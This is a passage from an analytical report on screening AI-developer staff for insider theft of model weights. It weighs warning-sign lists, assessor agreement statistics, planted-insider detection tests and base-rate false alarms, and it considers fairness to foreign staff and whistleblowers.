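| Unusual working hours | 35 out of 100 in SOFIT | A training run that failed at 3 a.m. |
| Money problems | Several spies in Shaw and Sellers's cases, but no clear effect in SOFIT | San Francisco rents |
| Weak performance | A low weight at PNNL and a modest one in SOFIT | An experiment that didn't work |
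| Lasting grievance, for example over promotion | The highest single weight at PNNL, and a clear effect in SOFIT | A manager who made a bad decision |
| Failed attempts to use a privilege | 78 out of 100 in SOFIT | Out-of-date permissions |
| Large data transfers | The most influential class in SOFIT | Moving a dataset between clusters |

The proposal is right to reject personality screening. PNNL's researchers reported that people at the laboratory believed self-centredness became more common as scientists gained seniority. A company that screened out self-centred people might therefore lose some of its best researchers. The trait would also have made little difference to how the experts ranked SOFIT's cases.

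Stress is even less useful for telling researchers apart. SOFIT lists job pressure, heavy workloads, long hours and a lack of breaks, but it classifies them as facts about the organisation. An entire team may experience all four in the month before a big release. When everyone shares these signs, they cannot help an assessor choose between team members, though they might indicate that staff are more likely to make careless mistakes that month.

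A lasting grievance is the best-supported of the personal warning signs. It appears in case files, experts rank it highly, and a manager can often address it. However, it fits sabotage and revenge better than theft for profit, and at an AI developer it is easy to confuse with dissent. SOFIT lists being "overly critical" and "rebellious" as indicators, and a researcher who keeps objecting to a skipped safety test could match both.

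The technical signs have the strongest support overall, but they need adjusting before an AI developer can use them. Large data transfers are unusual in most offices, but engineers who train models make them every week, so a developer would have to look at what they moved and where it went. Using personnel data to direct technical monitoring, as the proposal suggests, could help. For example, when someone resigns, the developer could check their file transfers more closely for evidence of wrongdoing, without treating the resignation itself as evidence.

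Checking on colleagues' welfare is worthwhile whether or not it prevents any theft. Under the proposal, such reports should lead mostly to support. A company should keep these conversations, like whistleblowers' reports, out of its security files unless someone reveals a specific danger. US disability law also limits how employers can use clinical tests to identify mental disabilities, as Greitzer and colleagues noted in 2010.

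### Matching experts is not the same as being right

Every R² in these studies measures how closely a model matches experts' opinions, so a model that perfectly copied a mistake the experts shared would have an R² of 1. Experts could plausibly share mistakes, because they seldom learn whether they were right. An investigator who clears an employee may never find out that the employee was stealing, and one who has an innocent engineer dismissed may still count the case as a success.

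Greitzer, Lee and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Design and Implementation of a Comprehensive Insider Threat Ontology* that nobody has validated SOFIT or its models against operational data with known outcomes. They had no access to such data, so they used expert judgements instead. *Insider Threat Detection*, a critical review, describes a similar problem in the wider field, where research methods rely on specialists' intuitions and on data that is either synthetic or inaccessible to other researchers.

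The PNNL team described the test its model needs. An organisation would record the twelve behaviours for several years without acting on them, keep track of who caused harm, and only then check whether the model had given those people higher scores. An AI developer would find this hard, because it would have to leave an engineer's access to the weights unchanged while his score rose, and after several years it might still have recorded only one or two thefts.

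## Whether assessors agree with one another

The evidence on whether assessors of insider risk agree comes mainly from corporate emails and American security clearances, with comparisons from counter-terrorism and psychiatry. None of it comes from an AI developer. People who read the same file tend to agree about what it contains, such as an angry message or a past offence, but agree less about the overall level of risk. It is hard to say how much less, because the same assessors can appear to agree very well or very poorly depending on which cases researchers give them.

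### Why 92% agreement can be poor

Suppose two assessors at an AI developer separately rate 100 employees' files as low or high risk.

| | Second assessor says low | Second assessor says high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor says low | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| First assessor says high | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 files, which sounds impressive. But two people who nearly always answer "low" will agree most of the time even if they never open the files. Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

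κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of files on which the assessors agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they do no better than chance. In the example, each assessor rates 94% of the files low and 6% high. If they handed out those ratings at random, both would say "low" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of files and "high" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. This makes pₑ 0.8872, so:

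κ = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128 ≈ 0.29

Kappa is low because high ratings are rare. If the assessors had assigned their ratings at random, with the same share of high ratings, they would have agreed on almost 89% of the files. Their actual agreement was about 3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 11. If they had each rated half the files high and still disagreed on eight, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.84. An assessor who rated every file low would agree with either of them on 94% of the files, which is more than they agree with each other, but kappa would be 0.

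The disagreement behind the low kappa is a problem for employees. Ten people received a high rating from at least one assessor, but only two received it from both. If a high rating means losing access to the model weights, whether the other eight keep theirs depends on which assessor reads their file. A low kappa does not prove that the assessors were careless, because when most employees are harmless, assessors have few chances to agree on a high rating. The four counts in the table are more informative than either the 92% agreement rate or the kappa of 0.29, and a company that tests its assessors should record all four.

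### Scores and the range of cases

For scores, or for ordered levels such as low, moderate and high, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form:

ICC = variance between files / (variance between files + variance from disagreement)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is close to 1 when ratings differ mainly because the files differ, and close to 0 when they differ mainly because assessors disagree about the same file. Some versions ignore a constant gap between a strict assessor and a lenient one. Assessments of insider risk should count that gap as disagreement, because a company that restricts access above a certain score will treat people differently depending on who scored them.

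Suppose assessors score files from 0 to 100. The variance between files is 400, so a typical file scores about 20 points from the average, and disagreement between assessors adds a variance of 100. The ICC is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.80. The same assessors then rate a group of very similar engineers, whose files have a variance of only 25. The assessors disagree by as many points as before, but the ICC drops to 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.20 because the files differ less from one another.

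"Reliability" can also mean internal consistency, which depends on how closely the items in a test correlate with one another. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive ShinyItemAnalysis Modules* (Martinková, Netík and Hladká, 2024) describes this as one of several ways to measure reliability. The items on a list of warning signs can correlate closely even when assessors disagree about how to fill it in. A company that buys a "reliable" assessment tool should therefore ask whether anyone has compared different assessors' ratings of the same people.

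### Anger and risk in Enron's emails

The most direct test of whether assessors agree about insider risk used emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. In *How often is Employee Anger an Insider Risk I?*, Shaw, Payri and colleagues (2013) had three coders rate the emails on two scales. One coder was a psychiatric nurse, and the other two had master's degrees in political psychology but no advanced training in threat assessment.

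One of the scales counts expressions of negativity. In the sentence "I deeply resent your intrusion", for example, a coder would record a negative feeling, a word that strengthens it and an accusation. The other scale covers signs of insider risk, such as preparations for an attack, a sense of victimisation, stress at work and rule-breaking. Several of these signs are part of the critical path that Shaw later described with Sellers.

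| Messages | ICC for negativity | ICC for insider risk |
|---|---|---|
| 75 random Enron emails | 0.975 | 0.862 |
| 994 random Enron emails | 0.919 | 0.915 |
| Messages from 13 sources chosen for known problems | 0.969 | 0.731 |

The 0.915 in the middle row is probably too high. Shaw and colleagues suspect that the many zero scores inflated it, since 958 of the 994 emails showed no sign of insider risk. An email that every coder scores zero adds no disagreement to the calculation. Two emails scored far higher than the rest and account for most of the variation, so the result depends heavily on whether the coders agreed about those two.

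The bottom row shows a harder test, with messages from sources including people who later attacked their employers, disgruntled Enron staff who apparently did not, and users of online forums about anger, depression and money problems. The coders still agreed almost perfectly about negativity, but their agreement on insider risk averaged 0.731. For four of the 13 sources it fell just below 0.70, the minimum Shaw and colleagues considered acceptable.

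This pattern makes sense, because recognising resentment takes less interpretation than judging whether blame is excessive. At an AI developer, assessors would probably agree that Reed's messages to his manager were angry, but they might disagree about what the messages implied about the risk to the model weights. Assessors can also agree on a mistaken judgement. The risk scale treats complaints against colleagues or supervisors as a concerning behaviour in some workplaces, so coders could all agree that a researcher's complaint about a skipped safety test counts against her.

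### Expert rankings and security clearances

Experts also ranked invented cases for SOFIT, the catalogue of warning signs, but Greitzer and colleagues do not report how much the experts agreed. Only five of the cases were the same for every expert, which is too few for a reliable estimate. In the earlier study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the model predicted a new person's scores fairly well, which indirectly suggests that the ten people who scored its cases judged them fairly similarly.

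Security clearance decisions are a closer parallel to decisions about access at an AI developer. An adjudicator reads the results of a background investigation and decides whether someone may see classified information. In *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense*, Carney and Marshall-Mies (2000) gave 15 senior adjudicators 13 real but anonymised cases, one for each of the department's guidelines, which cover areas such as foreign influence, debt and drug use. The adjudicators worked separately and recommended granting or denying each clearance. The researchers deliberately chose complicated cases that were likely to produce disagreement.

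The adjudicators agreed with one another 81% of the time. In the nine cases with an official decision, their recommendations matched it only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The official adjudicators may have seen details that the researchers removed to protect people's identities, but whether a person was cleared still seems to have depended partly on who handled the case.

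Even the 81% may overstate how often two adjudicators would agree. If it is the average share of adjudicators on the majority side, a typical case split them about 12 to 3, and two picked at random from that group would agree only 66% of the time. Carney and Marshall-Mies concluded that there "may be a high level of consistency" among senior adjudicators, which seems generous for difficult cases.

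But they were right to choose difficult cases. In 1998 the department issued about 400,000 clearances and special access determinations, and denied or revoked only about 3,100. Two adjudicators who each rejected that share of applicants at random would agree more than 98% of the time, with a kappa of about zero. A test on ordinary applications could therefore have produced a high rate of agreement without showing that anyone could recognise a risky applicant.

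The study also surveyed about 300 people who apply the guidelines. They rated the guidelines on foreign preference, outside activities and misuse of computer systems among the least adequate. An AI developer would need rules on the same subjects, as Linwei Ding's undeclared companies show. If experienced government adjudicators find such rules unclear, a company shouldn't expect its staff to apply a new version consistently without detailed examples.

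Later official work does not settle how well adjudicators agree. *DOD Personnel* (2001), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, called for more consistency in decisions on top secret clearances. But it examined whether adjudicators consistently documented serious adverse information, and two people can document the same facts and still reach opposite decisions. Since 2009 the Department of Defense has also used software to approve some Secret-level cases that contain no adverse information, according to *Past Achievements*, a list of projects from PERSEREC, the defence research centre behind the 2000 study. The software applies its rules consistently, but people still decide the harder cases, where they are more likely to disagree.

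### Files on convicted terrorists

VERA-2R is a structured professional judgement tool used in counter-terrorism to assess the risk that someone will commit ideologically motivated violence. In *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023), two researchers each rated the files of 30 people convicted of terrorist offences in the Netherlands. Their agreement on the final judgement of low, moderate or high risk had an ICC of 0.81, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 0.91.

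Agreement on the individual factors averaged 0.79 but varied widely. It was 0.95 for a history of violent crime, which is largely a matter of record, 0.53 for planning or preparing an attack, and only 0.31 for whether the person had changed their view of the enemy. But the researchers reached 0.98 on one judgement about character, how susceptible someone was to influence or indoctrination, perhaps because the files discussed it explicitly.

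The conditions were better than a company's security team could expect. Both researchers worked at the institute that ran the study and had taken a two-day course in the tool. The files could include police reports, mental health assessments and court verdicts. The researcher who rated a case second knew which source the first had relied on, and both scored a factor as zero if the file didn't mention it, which removed some ordinary reasons for disagreement. Duits and Kempes note that agreement in everyday practice is often lower than among highly trained raters.

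Everyone in the sample had a terrorism conviction, so the researchers were distinguishing more dangerous offenders from less dangerous ones. A company would instead have to find one possible thief among hundreds of people who have done nothing wrong. The study therefore supports using structured judgement to investigate a few people about whom much is known, but provides little evidence about screening a whole workforce.

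Duits and Kempes also had one researcher rate a set of files again after at least six months. The ICC between her earlier and later final judgements was just over 0.8, about the same as between two different people. A competent assessor can therefore reach different conclusions from the same file on two readings, so an employer may be wrong to blame inconsistent ratings on one bad assessor.

### One checklist, two very different results

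V-RISK-Y is a 12-item checklist that hospital and care staff use to judge whether a young person aged 12 to 18 is likely to become violent. Youth violence is very different from theft of model weights, but the checklist uses the same method as VERA-2R and also ends with a choice of low, moderate or high risk. The pilot study, *Validation of a violence risk screening for youth in psychiatric inpatient care* (Roaldset, Gustavsen and colleagues, 2023), reached very different results from the follow-up, *Interrater reliability of the violence risk assessment checklist for youth* (Laake, Roaldset and colleagues, 2024). The studies' designs explain much of the difference.

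| | Pilot | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Who rated | 33 ward staff at one psychiatric unit in Oslo | 163 staff at psychiatric units and child protection institutions in Norway and Sweden |
| Cases | Eight short invented stories, of which each person rated between one and six | Three invented stories of about a page each, which staff rated in one sitting |
| Form | 12 items, plus a rating of each item's relevance to future violence | 12 items only |
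| Average total scores, out of 36 | From 18.4 to 25.0 | 16.2, 24.4 and 28.0 |
| ICC for the total score | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| ICC for the risk level | 0.42 | 0.97 |

A value of 0.42 counts as "poor" or "fair", depending on the textbook scale, while 0.97 is excellent on any scale. The revised form dropped the relevance ratings, which staff in the pilot had found confusing, and this may well have contributed to the higher agreement.

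The choice of cases probably mattered more. In the pilot, staff chose "low" on only three of the 86 forms with an overall rating, so they were mostly choosing between moderate and high. The follow-up had two fairly clear high-risk cases and one clear low-risk case. Among staff who gave a risk level, 115 of 147 rated a boy called Farhad high, 126 of 143 rated a boy called Peter high, and 124 of 136 rated a girl called Jeanette low.

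A simple calculation from these counts, with the three levels scored as 1, 2 and 3, gives an ICC of about 0.88. Without Jeanette's case, it falls to about 0.02, although two randomly chosen members of staff would still agree on the two boys about 72% of the time. The ICC falls because the boys' average ratings are almost identical, so very little of the remaining variation in ratings is between cases.

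The 0.97 is also less reliable than it looks. A mark beside it appears to mean that the statistical model failed to converge on a stable answer. The plausible range is also wide, from 0.71 to 1, because there were only three cases. The 0.81 for the total score may be a better guide, though its range is even wider, from 0.47 to 0.96.

Agreement on some individual items fell, however. The ICC for severe psychiatric symptoms dropped from 0.66 in the pilot to 0.01 in the follow-up, and the ICC for suspicion dropped from 0.76 to 0.14. Laake and colleagues suggest that their stories described few typical symptoms of mental illness, and that suspicion is hard to judge without seeing how someone behaves. Agreement therefore depends on the raters and the cases as well as the checklist, so a figure from one study can't be assumed to hold for other raters or cases.

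Measured agreement depends heavily on which cases assessors are given. A vendor could obtain near-perfect agreement on an insider risk tool by testing it only on obvious cases, such as contented employees and an engineer who had offered secrets to a rival, while a critic could get a figure close to zero by using thirty ambiguous files like Reed's. An AI developer's investigators would spend most of their time on people like Reed, because obvious cases need little discussion. The pilot's 0.42 is therefore the more realistic indication of how little they might agree.

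### What extra assessors add

If one assessor's rating is unreliable, a company can average several. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

Rₖ = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the ICC for a single assessor and k is the number of assessors. The formula follows from the definition of the ICC. Averaging k independent ratings leaves the differences between files as they were but divides the variance from disagreement by k. With the pilot's 0.42 and three assessors:

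R₃ = 3 × 0.42 / (1 + 2 × 0.42) = 1.26 / 1.84 ≈ 0.68

Two assessors would reach 0.59, five would reach 0.78, and it would take 13 to pass 0.90. Most of the benefit comes from the first few assessors, so three might be sensible for each person with access to a complete set of weights, but rating each of 2,000 employees three times would be a poor use of time.

Training and clearer instructions may cost less than adding assessors. If they raised a single assessor's ICC from 0.42 to 0.60, the average of two assessors' ratings would have an ICC of 0.75, which is higher than for the average of three untrained assessors. Published ICCs are not always directly comparable, because some studies report the figure for one rater and others for the average of several. Laake and colleagues cite research on a similar checklist for adults in which a single item had an ICC of 0.70 for one rater and 0.83 for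 the average.

The formula assumes that the assessors make independent errors. If a senior investigator says Reed looks guilty before the others have written anything down, the three ratings may be little more informative than one. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Three assessors who all regard having relatives in China as suspicious will produce a stable average while being consistently unfair to the same people.

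Disagreement between assessors can be useful if the company keeps their separate ratings. Laake and colleagues describe a 2000 study of a psychiatric ward in which McNiel and colleagues found that predictions of violence were more accurate when the people making them agreed. If two of Reed's assessors say "low" and the third says "high", the company should find out what the third noticed before settling on "moderate".

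### A study that an AI developer could run

None of these studies tested agreement between assessors at an AI developer or reports that anyone else has. To run such a test, a developer would mainly need written case files that cover the full range of risk and assessors who work independently.

About 30 files would be a reasonable start. Duits and Kempes calculated that, with two ratings per case, they needed 28 cases to distinguish good agreement (an ICC of 0.75) from barely acceptable agreement (0.40). Adding files is more useful than adding raters, as the wide ranges in the follow-up study of V-RISK-Y show. The developer could invent the files or thoroughly disguise real ones, so that no employee's career depended on the exercise.

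Each file should describe the person's job, access, conduct and computer use, and include the kind of innocent explanation found in real files. Some files should describe employees with nothing unusual about them. Others should resemble Reed's, and a few should contain strong evidence, such as unexplained copying of weights before a move to a rival. The developer should report agreement separately for the difficult middle group, because agreement on the easy cases at either end could hide disagreement about this group.

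The assessors should be people who would do this work in practice, such as security investigators, personnel staff and research managers. A manager may see a large download as routine where an investigator sees theft. Each assessor should rate every file without discussing it, and rate the likelihood of harm separately from its possible severity. With a single combined rating, two people could both choose "high", one because Reed seems angry and the other because he can read the weights. The same exercise could test whether assessors put jobs such as Reed's in the same sensitivity tier.

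A developer could also use pairs of files that differ in one detail. In one version an engineer has reported a skipped safety test to a regulator, and in the other she hasn't. If assessors who see the first version rate her a higher risk on average, they are treating a report that the law may protect as a warning sign, which an agreement figure alone would not reveal.

Comparing assessors' ratings of the same written file misses an important source of disagreement. In a real investigation, assessors first decide which logs to search and whom to interview, so two of them might assemble quite different files on the same person. For example, the Google investigator who first questioned Ding had not seen his older uploads. A second investigator who searched the old logs would have reached a different rating, even if the two would have agreed on any file they had both read. A developer could measure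 this kind of disagreement by planting a fictional employee's records in a test system and having two investigators start from the same alert.

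## Whether warning signs predict harm, and how many innocent staff they flag

In the most informative public tests, researchers added the activity of invented malicious insiders to real computer records, and monitoring software usually ranked it as more suspicious than that of ordinary staff. But there is much less evidence on whether warning signs predict real theft or sabotage. Malicious insiders are also so rare that even an accurate method would mostly flag innocent people.

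### Three ways to test a method

*Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* (Greitzer and Ferryman, 2013) describes three ways to test a tool that rates insider risk. The easiest is to compare its ratings with those of experts, as Greitzer's earlier study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did. This can show that the tool reproduces expert opinion, which may save the experts some work, but not that the opinion is correct.

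A company can also run this test on its own staff. In a hypothetical example from Greitzer and Ferryman, a tool picks the 50 people it rates riskiest out of 5,000, and the researchers mix them with 50 others chosen at random. A panel that doesn't know which are which would want to investigate 24 people from the tool's list and one from the random list, so the tool has an "enrichment ratio" of 24. Without the tool, investigators would have to examine 24 times as many people to find the same number the panel would want to investigate. But the ratio depends on the panel's opinion of who is worth investigating. If the panel and the tool both treat angry emails as suspicious, the ratio will be high even if anger has nothing to do with theft.

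Researchers can also test a tool by adding records of invented or known offenders to data on ordinary people and checking whether the tool flags them. This can measure how well the tool detects cases of that kind, provided the planted cases are realistic.

In a demonstration, Greitzer and Ferryman scored the emails of 167 people for word patterns linked to personality traits, then added writing by six notorious people, including the spy Aldrich Ames, Benedict Arnold and Adolf Hitler. The six received the six highest scores for neuroticism. However, Arnold wrote in the eighteenth century, and the sample from another spy, Anna Chapman, was only 82 words long. A program that recognised writing unlike modern office email might have picked out the six just as well. Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge the differences between the samples and present the exercise mainly as an illustration of the statistics.

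In the most rigorous test, researchers apply the method to records of real people, some of whom are known to have later done harm, and count the hits, misses and false alarms. Only this test can establish that warning signs predict harm. It requires records from before the harm took place, and records of ordinary staff as well as offenders.

Testing whether warning signs predict harm also requires a lot of people. Greitzer and Ferryman suggest that perhaps 0.05% of a workforce, or even 0.01%, should concern a security team. At the lower rate, a random sample of 10,000 employees has a 37% chance of including no such person. For an AI developer with 5,000 staff, the chance is 61%, and even a flawless year-long study there could have nobody to detect.

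### How little is known from real outcomes

Allen, Parsons and colleagues reviewed the research for the US Department of Homeland Security in *Examining Best Practices in Threat Assessment from an Insider Threat Perspective*. They report that the critical path, the best-known model of how employees become dangerous, still has limited empirical validation, though researchers are collecting more data. Critics have made a similar complaint about other models, including SOFIT, a large catalogue of warning signs.

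Most of the evidence on outcomes comes from offenders alone. Greitzer and Ferryman cite a 2005 study by Shaw and Fischer in which nine of ten insiders had had a serious crisis at work, and nearly all had shown signs of disgruntlement months before they attacked. They conclude that managers could have prevented most of these attacks by acting in time. That may be true of those ten people, but the figures, like those from other case files, include no comparison group of harmless staff.

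A better study would match each known insider with several colleagues who held similar jobs at the same time. Assessors would then rate everyone's files without knowing who did harm. Several AI developers might be able to pool their few cases through a trusted third party.

Allen and colleagues warn that when incidents are rare, whether any have occurred since a programme began is a poor measure of how well it works. A developer that expects one theft every ten years will probably see none in the three years after it buys a monitoring tool, even if the tool does nothing.

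### Planted insiders at a real company

The largest set of planted-case tests came from ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began in 2011. One of its projects was PRODIGAL, a prototype built by four universities and the contractor SAIC, whose team later worked under the name Leidos.

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity*, by Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, describes the first results from the PRODIGAL team's software. A large, unnamed company supplied anonymised records of about 5,500 people's logins, emails, file use, printing and web browsing, roughly 1,000 actions per person per day. A separate team led by CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote scenarios based on known insider cases, chose real employees who resembled the people in each scenario, and added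 invented malicious actions to their records. The PRODIGAL team learned whose records had been altered only after its software had ranked everyone.

The software ranked "user-days", each of which is one person's activity on one day. The September 2012 records contained 98 planted user-days across 13 people. The table compares a general detector of unusual behaviour with one designed to find the leader of a group stealing company secrets.

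| Detector | AUC | Planted days in the top 50 | In the top 500 | In the top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 |
| Group leader | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 |

AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen planted day above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The general detector scored 0.970, but 48 of its top 50 days were ordinary. An analyst would have had to read its top 5,000 days to find 72 of the 98 planted ones. That is a detection rate of 73% and a false alarm rate of about 4%, but because only about 0.08% of all days were planted, just 1.4% of those 5,000 were.

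The group leader detector had a much lower AUC than the other detector but was far more useful for a small security team with limited time. The 500 days it ranked highest included 43 planted ones, or 8.6%. It found almost nothing after that, because it excluded days that didn't match its definition of a group leader.

These figures are too harsh in one way, because an analyst needs only one suspicious day to start looking at a person. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, describes two planted groups of three employees who conspired to steal secrets and start their own company. The malicious actions made up only about 0.5% of each person's activity that month, yet the first planted day ranked 17th for one group and 13th for the other, out of about 150,000. Those rankings are impressive, but they came from the best detector, which the researchers could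 identify only because they knew which activity was planted.

In *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, Goldberg, Young and colleagues combined many detectors into a single ranking, because a security team would not know in advance which one to trust. They tested the ranking over 16 months with 54 planted cases based on 28 scenarios. Its monthly AUC was between 0.75 and 0.93, typically within about 5% of the best single detector's.

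The combined ranking also usually did better than the detectors that specialists had designed around known types of insider. In June 2013 the planted cases included three thefts by screenshot. The detector for theft of company secrets scored 0.98 on one of them and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, on the other two. The combined ranking scored 0.99, 0.81 and 0.93. A detector modelled on past thieves can evidently fail when a new thief uses a slightly different method.

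None of these results measures how often the software would catch real insiders. The researchers treated all the company's real staff as innocent, a reasonable assumption that nobody could check, so they would have counted any real thief the software found as a false alarm. Goldberg and colleagues state that, for this reason, they could not measure the true false alarm rate.

The planted cases also had to fit within a calendar month. CERT found that about two thirds of known cases do, but Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files over about a year, and someone who copies a little every week may never have an unusual day.

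PRODIGAL's evidence also concerns computer use, so it is little help in judging most of the signs on experts' lists, such as debts, drinking or a difficult personality. In 2013 Senator and colleagues described the system as not yet ready for deployment. *Proactive Detection of Insider Threats with Graph Analysis and Learning (PRODIGAL)* (Reardon, Goldberg and Phillips, 2017) reports that the team had run its detectors more than 1,800 times by the end of the project, but it recommends a full evaluation with working analysts as future work.

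### Five insiders among 5,000 staff

Suppose an AI developer has 5,000 staff, five of whom are malicious. It uses a method that flags 80% of malicious staff and 5% of innocent staff. No public study has shown that a list of warning signs performs this well on real insiders.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Innocent | 250 | 4,745 | 4,995 |
| Total | 254 | 4,746 | 5,000 |

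The method catches four of the five, but 250 of the 254 people it flags are innocent. The chance that a flagged person is malicious is:

4 / (4 + 250) ≈ 1.6%

The share of flagged staff who are malicious is much lower than the share of malicious staff whom the method flags, because there are 999 innocent employees for every malicious one, and even a small percentage of the innocent is a lot of people. People often confuse the two shares and expect around 80% of flagged staff to be malicious.

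If the company could cut the false alarm rate to 1% without missing any more malicious staff, it would flag about 50 innocent people. The chance that a flagged person is malicious would rise to 4 in 54, or about 7%. For half of those flagged to be malicious, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%, or one in every 1,250 innocent people.

Assuming that five in 5,000 staff are malicious is also pessimistic. That is twice the higher of the two rates that Greitzer and Ferryman suggest, and ten times the lower. With a 5% false-alarm rate, only about 0.8% of flagged staff would be malicious at their higher rate, and about 0.16% at their lower one.

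The flag is still useful for deciding where to look first. The average employee has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, compared with about 1.6% for a flagged employee and about 0.02% for one who is not flagged. But the flag is very weak evidence against any particular person.

In 2003 the US National Research Council made the same point about polygraph tests, which government agencies use to screen staff for spies. Its example assumed that 10,000 people took the test, that ten of them were spies, and that the test's accuracy was equivalent to an AUC of 0.90. The council considered two thresholds for failing the test.

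| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first threshold, an agency would investigate 1,606 people to find eight of the ten spies. With the second it would investigate only 41, but eight spies would pass, and the agency might then trust them more than before. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. An AI developer that uses any score with a cut-off faces the same trade-off, because moving the cut-off to flag fewer innocent staff also means missing more of the real threats.

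### Whether a flag need only start a review

Supporters of screening can reply that flags would only start a proportionate review of the 254 people, not lead to their dismissal. An analyst would look for an ordinary explanation and usually find one. Reed's unusual downloads, for instance, had an innocent explanation that his manager could have given in five minutes.

The strength of this reply depends on the number of reviews and how long each takes. In the example, the company carries out about 64 reviews for every malicious employee it flags. If each takes two hours, all 254 take 508 hours, or about three months of one analyst's time, which a large developer can easily spare.

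A serious investigation, with interviews and a search of old logs, might take 20 hours. One round would then take 5,080 hours, or nearly three analysts' work for a year. At $250,000 per analyst, the figure Greitzer and Ferryman use in their example, this would cost about $700,000. If the company ran a round every month and mostly flagged different people each time, it would need more than 30 analysts. If the false alarm rate were 1%, one round would require only 54 reviews and about 1,080 hours.

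Even the expensive version could be worth the money if it prevented the theft of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But a review prevents a theft only if the analyst recognises the thief. When Google first questioned Ding, for example, it did not uncover his earlier uploads. If reviewers recognise half of the four malicious insiders who reach them, the company stops only two of its five. Quick reviews are cheap and easier on innocent staff, but a thief can get through them more easily.

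A second check can help if it relies on different information. The PRODIGAL researchers also intended their rankings as the first stage of a longer process. Suppose the company gives the 254 flagged people another test as accurate as the first. About three of the four malicious employees and 12 or 13 of the innocent ones would remain, so roughly one person in five on the final list would be malicious. This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but an engineer who works nights on a failing training run may trigger one alert for odd hours and another for large file transfers, both for the same innocent reason.

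The company could also limit screening to the people who could do the most damage. If 200 employees can reach the model weights, a 5% false alarm rate produces about ten false alarms. Each flagged employee still has only about a 1.6% chance of being malicious, assuming that employees with access are no more likely to be malicious than other staff. But ten careful reviews are manageable, and the company avoids casting suspicion on 240 people who could not have stolen the weights.

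Reviews can also become disproportionate. Greitzer and Ferryman write that the standard answer when a tool flags someone who has done nothing wrong is to do nothing, but that lawyers and counterintelligence staff may prefer to watch the person more closely and collect evidence that would stand up in court, while other security staff may want to act at once to protect the company. Confronting the person could amount to harassment, make a stressful situation worse, or lead to a lawsuit. Six months of secret surveillance goes far beyond a five-minute review, and about 98% of the employees flagged in the example would be innocent.

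The reply therefore justifies a short, confidential check of records that does not affect the person's career. It does not justify removing someone's access or delaying a promotion because of the flag alone.

### Who bears the cost of mistakes

An overall false alarm rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 staff are foreign nationals, who are no more likely than anyone else to steal. The company's method adds points for relatives abroad and foreign travel, so it flags 8% of innocent foreign staff and 3% of the others. That produces 160 false alarms among foreign staff and 90 among the rest, again 250 in total. Foreign staff are 40% of the workforce but receive 64% of the false alarms.

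Analysts who spend most of their time on foreign employees will find most of the minor rule-breaking there, and next year's assessors may wrongly take that as proof that the points were justified. Singling out foreign employees could also drive researchers to rivals, as a ban on foreign staff could. A company should calculate a method's false alarm rate separately for each large group before using it on anyone.

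Monitoring may also flag whistleblowers, because copying documents to prove that the company skipped a safety test can look like theft in the logs. Seeing a few whistleblowers investigated is enough to make colleagues keep quiet. The company then misses warnings about its own models, and a frustrated employee who no longer trusts the internal channels may go to a newspaper instead.

Treating distress as a warning sign gives staff a reason to hide it. An engineer with large debts may avoid asking for help if she thinks it will lead to a security review. If a foreign recruiter later offers to pay those debts, the company would especially want her to report the offer, but it has given her a reason not to. Distress also becomes less useful as a warning sign when staff hide it, because it no longer appears in the files of the people it was meant to identify.

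The one malicious employee the example method misses could be the one who copies the weights. A company can't undo that theft the way it can apologise for an unnecessary review, so security staff may reasonably accept dozens of false alarms to avoid one miss. But lowering the threshold enough to catch that employee could add hundreds more reviews, and each would get less attention. The same analysts might prevent more harm by instead enforcing two-person approval for copying the weights.

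### Why agreement cannot repair weak prediction

Having several assessors rate each person does not solve these problems, because they may all make the same mistakes. If three assessors use the same list of signs and agree on every case, they will flag the same 254 people, 250 of whom are innocent.

A standard formula from test theory shows how little there is to gain:

observed correlation with harm = correlation with perfectly consistent ratings × √reliability

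Suppose that perfectly consistent ratings of the warning signs would have a correlation of 0.10 with harm, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. With a reliability of 0.42, one assessor's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.065. Averaging three assessors' ratings would raise the reliability to 0.68 and the correlation to about 0.08. Adding more assessors could not raise the correlation above 0.10, because even perfectly consistent ratings of these signs would predict harm no better than that. To predict harm better, the company needs more informative signs, which it can identify only by testing them against outcomes.

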